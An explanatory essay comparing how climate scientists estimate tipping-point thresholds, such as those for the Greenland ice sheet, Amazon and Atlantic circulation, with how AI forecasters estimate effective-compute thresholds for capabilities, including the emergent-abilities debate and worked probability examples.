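# Climate tipping-point thresholds as an analogue for AI capability thresholds

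## Climate tipping points and AI compute thresholds in outline

A climate tipping point is a level of global warming beyond which change in a large part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet or a rainforest, continues on its own. An AI compute threshold is the amount of computation at which developers could first train a system with a given capability, such as doing most office work. Nobody knows exactly where either kind of threshold lies, so climate scientists estimate a range of temperatures for each tipping point, and some AI forecasters estimate a range of computation for a capability. Both groups then compare the range with a projection of warming or computing growth to estimate how likely the world is to cross the threshold by a given year.

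The resemblance between climate and AI thresholds is in method. A known physical mechanism produces an ice sheet's threshold, but it is an open question whether AI capabilities have thresholds at all.

### Tipping elements and the warming that drives them

The surface of the Greenland ice sheet is high up, where the air is cold. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air, which speeds up the melting. This is a positive feedback, a change that amplifies itself. Most positive feedbacks amplify a change only to a limited extent, but Greenland's can grow strong enough to drive the melting by itself. Past that point, as Lenton, Abrams and colleagues (2023) explain in *Key concepts*, a chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report, the ice sheet shrinks to a much smaller size or disappears, even if the temperature rises no further. It would regrow only in a climate colder than the preindustrial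 one. Its complete loss would raise the sea level by about seven metres.

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) gives a best estimate of 10,000 years for the Greenland ice sheet's collapse and a minimum of about 1,000. The world could cross the threshold within a few decades and feel most of the effect long afterwards, so the probability of crossing it by 2100 should not be read as the probability of seven metres of sea-level rise by then.

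A tipping element is a large part of the Earth system, on the order of 1,000 kilometres across or more, that can shift to another state in this way. The threshold is the level of warming beyond which the shift sustains itself. A strong feedback does not guarantee a threshold. When Arctic sea ice melts in summer, it uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. Researchers counted this ice as a tipping element for years, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues removed it because the feedback is not strong enough to sustain the loss if warming stops.

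The term "tipping element" comes from *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (Lenton, Held and colleagues, 2008). The phrase "tipping point" is older. David Armstrong McKay, interviewed by McKenzie (2025) in *Metaphors can grow legs*, traced it to a 1950s paper on racial segregation and credited its popularity to Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 book. Climate scientists began to use it informally around 2004. They already had evidence to apply it to, because ice and seabed cores had shown since the 1960s that past climates sometimes changed abruptly, in parts of the Greenland record by ten degrees within a few decades.

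The 2008 paper added a definition, a list and a first attempt at locating the thresholds. It identified nine candidates, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where several of the paper's authors worked, the list drew on a 2005 workshop of 36 climate scientists in Berlin, the judgements of 52 experts and the existing literature. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, one of the authors, described the result as a "mini-IPCC-report", after the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. The literature has since become large. *Uneven attention to climate tipping points*, a survey of research from 2000 to 2025, covers 20,736 records on 14 tipping elements, with Greenland and the Atlantic circulation receiving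 most of the attention.

The formal definition in the 2008 paper relies on a control parameter, or driver. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review of the field, restates the definition in terms of a critical value of the driver, beyond which a tiny further change causes a large change in the system. For climate tipping elements, the driver is global mean warming above the preindustrial level. This choice is convenient because one number serves for every element, but it is a simplification for some of them. Clearing land for farming, for example, could push the Amazon towards its threshold without any warming.

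### Computation as the driver in AI

Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations that gradually adjust it to fit its data. Each operation is called a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. Because these totals are so large, forecasters write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

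Training compute alone understates progress because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters correct for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Effective compute is the driver on the AI side of the analogy. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as those of the base year, the effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

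Forecasting directly when AI will gain a capability is hard because capabilities have no natural unit for plotting a trend. Computation has one, and its growth depends on things that economists already study. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from investment in chips, data centres and research, converts the money into a stock of effective compute, and converts that into the share of economic tasks that AI can automate. The justification is that AI progress has come mainly from accumulating effective compute. A forecaster who accepts this can ask instead how much effective compute a capability needs and when somebody will have that much.

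Ajeya Cotra made the approach well known with a 2020 report. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, added a forecast of algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a 50% chance of AGI by that year. AGI is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but later models still use the method. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* both estimate the computation required in Cotra's way, but they also include a feedback effect missing from the 2020 report. As AI automates parts of AI research, effective compute grows faster and AGI arrives sooner.

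The method also lets forecasters express disagreements about the nature of intelligence as different estimates of the compute that AGI requires. In *AI Timelines*, an online discussion between several forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo traced his disagreement with Cotra to this estimate. His distribution was centred a few factors of ten below hers, partly because he put less trust in the comparison with the brain. He also expected that training mostly on short tasks, with a little training on long ones, would be enough.

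Effective compute is at least as much of a simplification as global mean temperature. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* leaves out data supply and quality, and that it reduces all algorithmic progress to a single multiplier even though some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones.

### From a range to a probability of crossing

A probability distribution shows how likely the threshold is to lie in each part of a range. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* (Iseri, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2018) uses a range of 1.0 to 4.0 °C for Greenland, and defines the threshold as the warming at which the surface of the ice sheet loses more through melting than it gains from snow. The simpler of its two distributions spreads the probability evenly, so the threshold has about a 3.3% chance of lying within any given tenth of a degree.

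Adding up the shares from the bottom of the range gives the cumulative probability, the chance that the threshold lies at or below a given temperature. With the even spread, it is zero at 1 °C, one third at 2 °C, one half at 2.5 °C and 100% at 4 °C. Iseri and colleagues' main version instead uses a lopsided curve, with a best estimate of 1.6 °C and a long tail towards 4 °C, because the studies they had read pointed to the lower part of the range. With this curve, the cumulative probability climbs at much lower temperatures.

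Armstrong McKay made the same point to McKenzie, saying that collapse becomes more likely as warming moves up through the range. Some of his colleagues had worried from the start that the phrase "tipping point" would suggest a precise number. Gerrit Lohmann, a climate scientist quoted in Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points*, prefers "critical ranges" because natural fluctuations can tip a system somewhat sooner or later. Part of the range's width therefore comes from chance, which better measurement would not remove, and the rest from what scientists don't yet know.

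A threshold distribution for AI works the same way, with effective compute on the axis instead of temperature. Forecasters usually mark that axis in factors of ten because their uncertainty spans many of them.

The other ingredient is the trajectory, the path of the driver over time. It can be a scenario, which describes what happens if governments or companies act in a certain way, or a forecast with its own uncertainty, but it is often a mixture of the two. Iseri and colleagues used scenarios in which governments aim at a given temperature for 2100. Each scenario still leads to a range of temperatures because nobody knows the exact climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

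If the trajectory were certain, the probability of crossing by a given date would simply be the cumulative probability at the highest level the driver has reached by then. Where the trajectory is uncertain, one takes each possible level, finds the cumulative probability there, and averages the results according to how likely each level is:

P(crossed by date *t*) = sum over levels *d* of P(driver peaks at *d* by *t*) × P(threshold ≤ *d*)

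Suppose that warming by 2100 has a 25% chance of peaking at 1.5 °C, a 50% chance of peaking at 2 °C and a 25% chance of peaking at 3 °C. With the even spread for Greenland, the cumulative probabilities at those levels are one sixth, one third and two thirds, and the weighted average is 37.5%. The formula assumes that the position of the threshold and the path of the driver are independent.

Iseri and colleagues did the continuous version of this sum. With the lopsided curve, the probability of passing Greenland's threshold by 2100 was 24.8% if governments aim for 1.5 °C, 44.5% if they aim for 2 °C, and 88.1% under business as usual. With the even spread, the figures were 13.6%, 26.4% and 77.6%. The choice of curve matters most when the driver has only just entered the range. Using the lopsided curve instead of the even spread nearly doubles the probability for the 1.5 °C target but raises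 it by only about an eighth under business as usual. The same caution applies to AI forecasts for the next few years, which depend heavily on the low end of the assumed distribution.

In a hypothetical AI version, a forecaster believes that a capability needs between 10 and 10,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run so far, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the three tenfold intervals in that range. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, it enters the range after two years, and the probability of having crossed the threshold is one third after four years, two thirds after six and 100% after eight. If it grows tenfold every year, each of these times is halved, even though the forecaster's estimate of the compute required has not changed.

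### Earlier comparisons of the two fields

As of October 2026, no published work appears to systematically compare how climate scientists and AI forecasters estimate thresholds. Existing comparisons mostly concern institutions, especially the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to review climate science for governments.

In a blog post, Trevor Klee urged people who predict AGI to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), arguing that it helped give climatologists a shared picture of their field and influence with policymakers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, run pilots modelled on the IPCC's process, in which working groups divide up the subject and each assessment report includes a summary for policymakers.

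Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were more guarded. They liked the arrangement in which independent teams build their own models and a central body synthesizes the results. They also noted that the panel works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI developers have commercial reasons to exert the same kind of pressure. These points concern how a body might publish a threshold probability and don't address how to estimate it.

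Other writers compare the timing of the two risks or the arguments around them. The preprint *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* asks what climate researchers should work on if AI risks arrive before many climate impacts do. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a writer who has spent a career persuading businesses to care about climate change finds the "form and framing" of AI safety debates familiar, but not the content.

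In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) applies the mathematics of tipping, specifically the theory of sudden jumps, to AI systems. The paper examines when random fluctuations of a control parameter near a threshold would produce extreme damage. Estimating an unknown threshold is a separate problem.

The two practices are most alike in their tools. Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate, and Iseri and colleagues intended their crossing probabilities for use in such models. Epoch AI also calls *GATE* an integrated assessment model. In an optional component of *GATE*, investors are unsure how much compute automation requires and revise their beliefs as results come in, so the threshold distribution changes as compute increases.

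## What the threshold is and what it is measured in

A probability of crossing a threshold makes sense only if the threshold exists and the driver measures the distance to it. Climate scientists can name the physical cause of an ice sheet's threshold, but they disagree about whether some other tipping elements have one. AI researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly at all. The two drivers, warming and effective compute, also leave out things that can move a threshold, and effective compute is far harder to measure.

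### How a feedback produces a threshold

If a metre of melting in a feedback like Greenland's causes another half metre, which causes another quarter, and so on, the total comes to two metres. More generally, if each round of melting is a fraction *f* of the one before, the total is the initial melting multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), which is finite as long as *f* is below one. In this simplified picture, the threshold is the warming at which *f* reaches one. At that point every round is as large as the last, and the melting continues even if the temperature stops rising. For Arctic summer sea ice, *f* stays below one.

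*Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (Möller, Högner and colleagues, 2024) models four tipping elements in a way that shows why a shift is hard to undo. In the model, an element such as the Greenland ice sheet has two stable states over part of the temperature range, one with ice and one without. When warming passes the threshold, the state with ice stops being stable and the element shifts to the ice-free state. That state is still stable just below the threshold, so cooling to that point does not bring the ice back, an effect called hysteresis.

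### The definitions recommended in November 2025

The IPCC's glossary had defined a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. In November 2025, 73 scientists met in Paris to clarify their terms before the IPCC writes its seventh assessment report, the first with a chapter devoted to such changes. The IPCC held the workshop with the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates climate research internationally. According to the workshop's report, WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the participants found the glossary's definition too vague. Scientists were using the term in conflicting ways, some systems have several thresholds, and "irreversible" is unclear without a timescale.

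The participants recommended defining tipping systems instead of tipping points. A tipping system, or tipping element, is a part of the Earth system that undergoes self-reinforcing changes when it crosses a critical threshold. The changes must be abrupt, irreversible on human timescales, or both. This definition requires feedbacks, which the old one did not mention.

The participants also proposed a new definition of "abrupt". The glossary had defined an abrupt change as one much faster than was typical in the system's history. Under the proposed definition, a change is abrupt when the system's response speeds up out of proportion to the change in its driver. The change need not be fast on a human timescale, so a collapse that takes centuries can qualify.

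They also replaced the phrase "low-likelihood high-impact outcomes", because it suggested that the IPCC had assessed the likelihood and found it low. The new term, "high impact potential" events, covers events that have severe, large-scale consequences and whose probability is not well known. They now define cascading impacts as sequences of impacts that one event or trend sets off across natural or human systems.

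These are recommendations and may change in the assessment report. The participants did not choose between the terms "element" and "system", and they left "irreversible" and "human timescales" for others to define.

*High Impact events and tipping dynamics*, a separate WCRP assessment by Hegerl, Liddy and colleagues that is still in draft, uses a looser definition. It requires a plausible path to severe consequences and some or all of three traits: a feedback that sustains itself past a threshold, abruptness, and effective irreversibility. A system could therefore qualify by changing abruptly and irreversibly without a self-sustaining feedback. This definition suits an assessment of the worst risks, but a forecaster can't assume that everything that meets it has a threshold to estimate a probability distribution for.

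### Disputed thresholds and the meaning of crossing

At the workshop, participants questioned whether boreal forests, permafrost thaw and Antarctic sea ice are tipping elements at all. Among tropical forests, the Amazon has the strongest evidence for tipping, but large climate models show only local signs of it. Different models place these signs in different areas, and the simulated changes are not abrupt. Participants agreed much more about warm-water corals, where bleaching is already widespread.

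The Atlantic overturning circulation collapsed during ice ages and as they ended, so it can tip under some conditions. But present climate change starts from a much warmer climate. *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science for the Forthcoming IPCC Seventh Assessment* (Stocker, Belcher and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on whether a system that tipped in the past would do so again under present climate change, or at what levels of warming.

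Climate models can't easily settle which tipping points exist or where they lie, for reasons Lam and Majszak give in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment*. A model may lack the feedback that causes tipping, and the observations used to adjust it may come from a period without tipping. Modellers also tend to discard simulations that show abrupt changes or unstable states, which biases the remaining simulations towards stability. As a result, scientists rely on expert judgement for both questions.

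A threshold distribution that adds up to 100% assumes that a threshold exists. Multiplying it by the probability that one exists corrects for this. If experts think there is a 60% chance that a forest has a threshold, and a 50% chance that the threshold is below 3 °C if it exists, the probability that 3 °C of warming would cross it is 30%. AI forecasts need the same correction, because some capabilities may be impossible to reach with present methods, however much computation is used.

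Möller and colleagues define each critical temperature for warming that lasts at least as long as the element takes to tip. That time is 15 to 300 years for the Atlantic circulation, 50 to 200 for the Amazon, 500 to 13,000 for the West Antarctic ice sheet, and 1,000 to 15,000 for the Greenland ice sheet. If warming exceeds Greenland's threshold for only a few decades, the ice sheet may survive.

The formula in the previous section counts a crossing as soon as peak warming exceeds the threshold. Peak warming may be a fair guide to what happens to the Amazon, but an ice sheet is lost only if warming stays above the threshold for long enough. The chance of losing the ice is therefore lower than the chance the formula gives.

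### The dispute over abrupt abilities in AI

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, published by Jason Wei and colleagues in 2022, strongly influenced how people thought about AI thresholds. Large language models are systems trained to predict text. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Size could mean training compute, the amount of training data, or the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model (*Emergence*, 2025).

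Typically, models did no better than guessing on a task until they reached a certain scale, then suddenly did much better. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites one such threshold, at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and 13 billion parameters, where models became able to do arithmetic from a few worked examples. Figures like this made it look as though each ability had its own threshold scale, much as a climate tipping point has a threshold temperature. Wei and colleagues noted, however, that many abilities improve smoothly with scale, that some get worse, and that on other tasks no model beats guessing.

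Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument. For example, if an answer consists of ten symbols and earns credit only when every symbol is right, a model that gets each symbol right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per symbol it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The final scores stay near zero for a long time and then leap, although the underlying skill has improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that measures which give partial credit often turn the leap into a smooth curve.

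This explained many of the claimed jumps, but *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that the result applied to only some of the abilities on Wei's list. The result did not settle whether models ever acquire a skill suddenly. Two later experiments suggest that they do, but not at a fixed scale.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting values. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where the successful group became the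 larger one. Researchers who train one model at each size will usually see the jump and miss the gradual change in the share of successful models.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score, so Schaeffer's explanation does not cover this case. The result also counts against the idea that a skill appears at a definite scale, since models of the same size can have it or lack it. Still, no model succeeded unless it had at least three layers or at least two attention heads per layer, though this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

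To check the finding on real language models, the researchers made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the final layers of each, and continued training them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies did not answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all learned the format. A model three times as large learned it reliably at 10%.

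In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied training snapshots from a family of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained from ten different seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, while some smaller ones never did. Within a single run, the probability the model gave to the right answer stayed close to zero, then jumped between one snapshot and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed, but larger models learned earlier on average.

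The researchers also found that the jump happened because the model learned where in the text to look, for example at the number that followed the same sequence last time. When they copied these attention patterns from the later snapshot into the earlier one, the earlier one gained most of the ability. This is the closest AI equivalent to the melting mechanism in Greenland because it explains why the change is sudden.

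Both experiments used small models and narrow tasks, and nobody can afford to repeat the largest training runs dozens of times to see whether the pattern holds there. If it does, chance explains part of the width of an AI threshold distribution, as it does for climate thresholds, and two developers who use the same effective compute could get different results.

A more basic difference from climate tipping is that abrupt jumps in AI capability are not self-reinforcing in the sense of the November 2025 definition. A model that suddenly acquires a skill stops improving when training stops.

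### Capabilities defined by observers

Forecasters mostly care about much broader capabilities than copying a sequence. The AI Futures Model, for example, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", roughly an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Such a capability draws on hundreds of skills. If each skill appears suddenly but at a different scale, the overall ability rises gradually, and somebody has to decide what level of ability counts as an automated coder.

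That decision can move the threshold a long way. Suppose that the share of programming tasks an AI completes rises steadily from 20% to 95% as effective compute grows a thousandfold. Each tenfold increase then adds 25 percentage points. Raising the bar from 50% to 90% adds 40 points, which takes about 40 times the effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, two forecasters who disagree only about which bar defines the threshold will give dates a little over three years apart.

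Climate scientists also have to choose what to measure a threshold in, and the choice affects the number. Researchers have defined Greenland's threshold as a volume of ice and as a temperature, and Iseri and colleagues used the balance between melting and snowfall. But the ice sheet will survive or collapse whatever definition researchers choose, and nothing comparable happens when an AI passes 90%.

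A threshold defined by observers can still be worth forecasting. A company that could replace its programmers would behave differently from one that could not, so the threshold may mark a real change in the economy. But forecasters have to define it first, including the test, the success rate, the cost and how much human help is allowed. They should also specify whether crossing it means that one lucky training run succeeds or that most would. Those two points were far apart in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

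### AI that speeds up AI research

A closer match to climate tipping may be the point at which AI speeds up AI research enough to keep the process going. The arithmetic is the same as for the ice sheet. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to research that yields another 5%, then another 2.5%, and so on, the total is about 20%. Progress is faster than it would have been, but the additional gains shrink toward zero. If each improvement leads to another at least as large, the process continues.

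Two opposing forces determine which of these happens. The feedback strengthens as AI takes over a growing share of the research, but weakens as the easy discoveries run out and the remaining ones need larger experiments. For an ice sheet, the test is whether melting continues when the temperature stops rising. For AI, it is whether algorithms would keep improving just as fast if the supply of chips stopped growing. The answer is unknown, and forecasters build different assumptions about it into their models.

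Such a change would also be hard to reverse, because people would still know the algorithm after turning off the computers that found it. It would therefore meet much of the November 2025 definition. The parallel is weaker in other respects. Ice melts without anyone's help, whereas a company or a government can stop a research programme. The Earth's past also includes abrupt changes, but there has not yet been a case of runaway AI improvement from which to estimate a threshold.

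The feedback in AI research also differs from Greenland's in that it raises effective compute, which is the driver itself. Greenland's main feedback lowers the ice surface and has little effect on global temperature. Thawing permafrost is a better comparison, since it releases greenhouse gases that add to the warming. A forecast that treats threshold and trajectory as independent, as the formula in the previous section does, will be wrong wherever this feedback is strong.

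The automated coder is not necessarily a tipping point. AI research could start to sustain itself before a system can do all of a company's programming, or it could fail to do so even long after. The two thresholds therefore need separate forecasts.

### What warming stands in for

Global mean warming is a well-measured driver. Several groups, including NASA and the UK's Met Office, compile it independently from land and sea readings, and their results agree closely. But most tipping elements do not respond to it directly.

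The Atlantic circulation depends on how much fresh water enters the North Atlantic, and how fast it arrives may matter most. Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so it makes surface water less likely to sink and drive the current. The Amazon depends on moisture. For consistency, Möller and colleagues convert the fresh water and moisture thresholds into temperatures, using evidence from models and past climates. The conversion is reasonable as long as fresh water and moisture change with temperature as the evidence suggests.

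In the Amazon, a temperature threshold holds only for a given area of remaining forest, because deforestation lowers it. Stocker and colleagues note that corals face acidification and damage from industry and tourism as well as heat. In draft recommendations annexed to the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group I* (2026), the Paris workshop asked authors to consider pressures such as land use and pollution alongside greenhouse gases.

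A global average also hides regional differences. If the Atlantic circulation collapsed, Greenland would cool strongly, perhaps enough to stabilise its ice sheet. The same global temperature would then correspond to a colder Greenland than it does today.

Scientists could avoid the conversion by using each element's own driver, but the measurements are poor. Continuous monitoring of the Atlantic circulation began only in the 2000s, according to WCRP and IPCC, and the record is too short to separate a long-term trend from natural swings. Scientists have hardly any measurements of parts of the Southern Ocean's circulation. Temperature is therefore a compromise between the quantity that matters most and the one scientists know best.

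The speed of warming can matter as well as its level. A system that could adjust to slow warming may fail to keep up with fast warming and shift to another state, even if the temperature never passes the level at which the original state becomes unstable. Scientists call this rate-induced tipping. Ricarda Winkelmann of the Potsdam Institute told the Paris workshop that some ice basins in East Antarctica may be vulnerable to it. For such a system, 2 °C of warming over 50 years could have a different outcome from 2 °C over 300 years. A threshold distribution over temperature alone can't represent this, so forecasters would need a second axis for the rate of warming.

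Natural fluctuations can tip a system, which scientists call noise-induced tipping. This happens more easily as the system approaches a threshold, so crossing the threshold sometimes comes at the end of a period of rising danger.

### What effective compute leaves out

Nobody measures effective compute with an instrument. It is an index, the product of two estimates, and both are uncertain.

The first factor, training compute, is a definite number, but developers of the leading closed models generally keep it secret. Outsiders infer it from information such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. The second factor, algorithmic efficiency, is even harder to measure. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much computation old and new methods need to reach the same result. The estimate depends on which result they choose and on whether they count better data as a better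 method.

Small disagreements about the yearly gain compound quickly. Suppose two forecasters agree that training compute grows fourfold a year, but one thinks algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the other thinks ten times. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year for the first and 40-fold for the second, and after three years their estimates differ by a factor of 37. If a capability needs a million times today's effective compute, the first forecaster expects it in five and a half years and the second in less than four. If two groups of climate scientists disagreed this much about the temperature, they could not tell whether the world had warmed.

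Recent models show how heavily effective compute depends on the efficiency estimate. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. A forecaster can still show the driver rising by crediting GPT-5 with much better algorithms, which makes its effective compute higher.

If forecasters infer effective compute from what a model can do, they can't use it as independent evidence of what models will be able to do. Global temperature doesn't have this problem, because thermometers measure it independently of the state of the ice. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to estimate efficiency on one set of tasks and forecast performance on another, and even then the efficiency gains might differ between tasks.

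The experiments on abrupt abilities give reason to expect such differences. Baherwani and colleagues found that an alternative design was about ten times better than the standard one at learning the right pattern, but they saw this advantage on only one artificial task. A single efficiency multiplier would have to apply that advantage to every capability or to none.

Data affects the compute threshold for an AI capability much as deforestation affects the warming threshold for the Amazon. Zhao and colleagues found that adding more multiple-choice questions to the training mix had an effect similar to making the model larger. A developer with the right data can therefore reach a capability with less compute than the threshold distribution suggests, and one who is short of data may need more.

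Effective compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. Developers can let a trained model reason for longer or make several attempts, which often improves the result without further training. A capability that requires too much training compute today may therefore be available to someone willing to pay more per answer. A threshold in effective compute needs a stated allowance for inference, just as a temperature threshold for the Amazon needs a stated area of forest.

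## How climate scientists set threshold ranges

Climate scientists estimate tipping thresholds from indirect evidence because they cannot warm the Earth in an experiment to find out when, for example, the Greenland ice sheet starts to collapse. They use traces of past climates, measurements of the present one, and computer models. In their 2022 assessment, Armstrong McKay and colleagues used this evidence to give each of 16 tipping elements a minimum, a central and a maximum threshold. The ten scientists used their judgement of a large and uneven literature, rather than a formula, to set these numbers.

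### From published studies to three numbers

The team collected research published since the 2008 list of tipping elements and drew up a long list of candidates. For each candidate they recorded the evidence that change could become self-sustaining, the temperature at which that might happen, how reversible the change would be, how long it would take and what it would affect. Sixteen candidates qualified as tipping elements. Nine are "core" elements, whose loss would change how the whole Earth system works. The other seven matter mainly for their effects on people or because they are unique.

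For Greenland, one ice-sheet model gave a threshold of 1.6 °C, with a range of 0.8 to 3.2 °C. A second gave about 1.5 °C and a third 2.7 ± 0.2 °C. A fourth, which also simulated the atmosphere, showed no threshold for complete collapse, although some ice loss became irreversible at around 2 to 2.5 °C. Geological evidence suggests the ice sheet probably collapsed during a long warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the world was more than 1.5 °C warmer than in preindustrial times.

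From this, Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated a minimum of 0.8 °C, a central value of 1.5 °C and a maximum of 3 °C. A team that gave more weight to the third and fourth models could have defended a central value of 2 °C or more. The IPCC's 2021 report, which gave weight to the fourth model, found only limited evidence for irreversible loss below 3 °C.

Each range also has a confidence level. The team followed the IPCC's scale, which combines the quality of the evidence with how much studies agree. Their estimates for five elements follow.

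| Tipping element | Minimum (°C) | Central (°C) | Maximum (°C) | Confidence in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | High |
| Warm-water corals | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | High |
| Amazon rainforest | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | Low |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 1.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 | Low |

The wide ranges in these five rows have low confidence, but a wide range does not always mean low confidence. The narrowest of all 16 ranges, 1.5 to 1.7 °C for the abrupt loss of winter ice in the Barents Sea, has low confidence because it rests on two models. A range may be narrow only because few people have studied the threshold. The range for winter sea ice across the Arctic is much wider, at 4.5 to 8.7 °C, and the team has high confidence in it.

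The confidence levels are judgements too. The manuscript the team submitted to *Science*, *Updated assessment suggests >1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022), has the same 16 ranges as the published paper, but five of the confidence levels differ. Before publication, the team raised its confidence in Greenland's threshold from medium to high and lowered its confidence in the Amazon's from medium to low. It also lowered its confidence in the thresholds for the Barents Sea, the abrupt thaw of permafrost and the main East Antarctic ice sheet.

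### Evidence from past climates

Past climates are valuable evidence because they reflect every feedback, including those that models leave out. Two warm periods help to locate the threshold for ice loss from East Antarctica's low-lying basins. About 400,000 years ago, at 1.1 to 2.1 °C of warming, the sea was 6 to 13 metres higher than today. Ice loss from Greenland and West Antarctica could account for that rise without any from the East Antarctic basins. About three million years ago, at 2.5 to 4 °C, the sea was 5 to 25 metres higher, and the basins had probably lost some of their ice. In one model, the collapse of the largest basin becomes unavoidable at 3 to 4 °C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated the threshold at 3 °C, with a range of 2 to 6 °C.

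These clues are imprecise. A sea-level estimate of 5 to 25 metres fits several combinations of melted ice sheets. The warm periods also lasted for thousands of years, so they provide evidence about the effects of sustained warming but little about those of a brief peak.

Hysteresis also makes the temperature at which an ice sheet grew a poor guide to the temperature at which it will collapse. Greenland acquires a full ice cover only below about 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming, but once the ice has formed, it can survive at higher temperatures.

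Some past tipping events had causes other than global warming. North Africa shifted abruptly between desert and grassland several times as slow changes in the Earth's orbit altered the sunlight it received. These shifts are good evidence that the region can tip, but they do not give a threshold in degrees of global warming.

### What models show and what they miss

Climate models can simulate the warming now under way. The 2022 assessment draws heavily on a catalogue of abrupt changes in CMIP5, the collection of models that research centres ran for the IPCC's 2013 report. One of these changes affects the seas between Greenland and Canada, where sinking cold surface water helps to drive ocean currents. The sinking collapsed in nine runs of five models, at 1.1 to 2.0 °C of warming, and in one further run at 3.8 °C. The published range, 1.1 to 3.8 °C, is exactly the spread of those runs.

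A range made this way describes only the models in which a collapse occurred. Two CMIP5 models, a small minority, produced a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. One produced three collapses, with warming between 1.4 and 1.9 °C, and the other produced two, between 2.2 and 2.5 °C. In the rest, the circulation weakened gradually.

The IPCC concluded in 2021 that such models tend to make the circulation unrealistically stable, and they also leave out meltwater from Greenland, so a collapse may be more likely than they suggest. According to the supplement to Armstrong McKay and colleagues' manuscript, an extra 0.1 to 0.5 million cubic metres of fresh water per second could shut the circulation down. The range runs from 1.4 to 8 °C in large part because it is highly uncertain how much warming would deliver that much water.

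The Amazon's range is wide because the models disagree and have known faults. Two CMIP5 models show dieback, one at 2.5 °C and the other at 6.2 °C, while most newer models show none. Fewer trees die in the CMIP5 models than observers have counted dying in the real forest, and the models probably exaggerate how much extra carbon dioxide helps trees grow. Both errors make the simulated forest too hardy. The published range of 2 to 6 °C also assumes no deforestation, although people had already cleared about 17% of the forest.

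Selection adds to the bias. Lam and Majszak point out that modellers tend to discard runs with abrupt changes or unstable states, which affects how to read a count of models. If the Atlantic circulation collapses in a test run of today's climate, the modeller has good reason to suspect an error, since the real circulation has not collapsed. Adjusting the model until the collapse disappears may correct an error, or it may remove a sensitivity that the real ocean has.

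Suppose modellers build 40 versions of a model and the circulation collapses at 2 °C in ten of them. If they discard eight of those ten as faulty, two of the remaining 32 show a collapse, and the published rate is 6% instead of 25%. Nobody knows how many versions modellers have discarded in practice, so nobody can correct the published rate.

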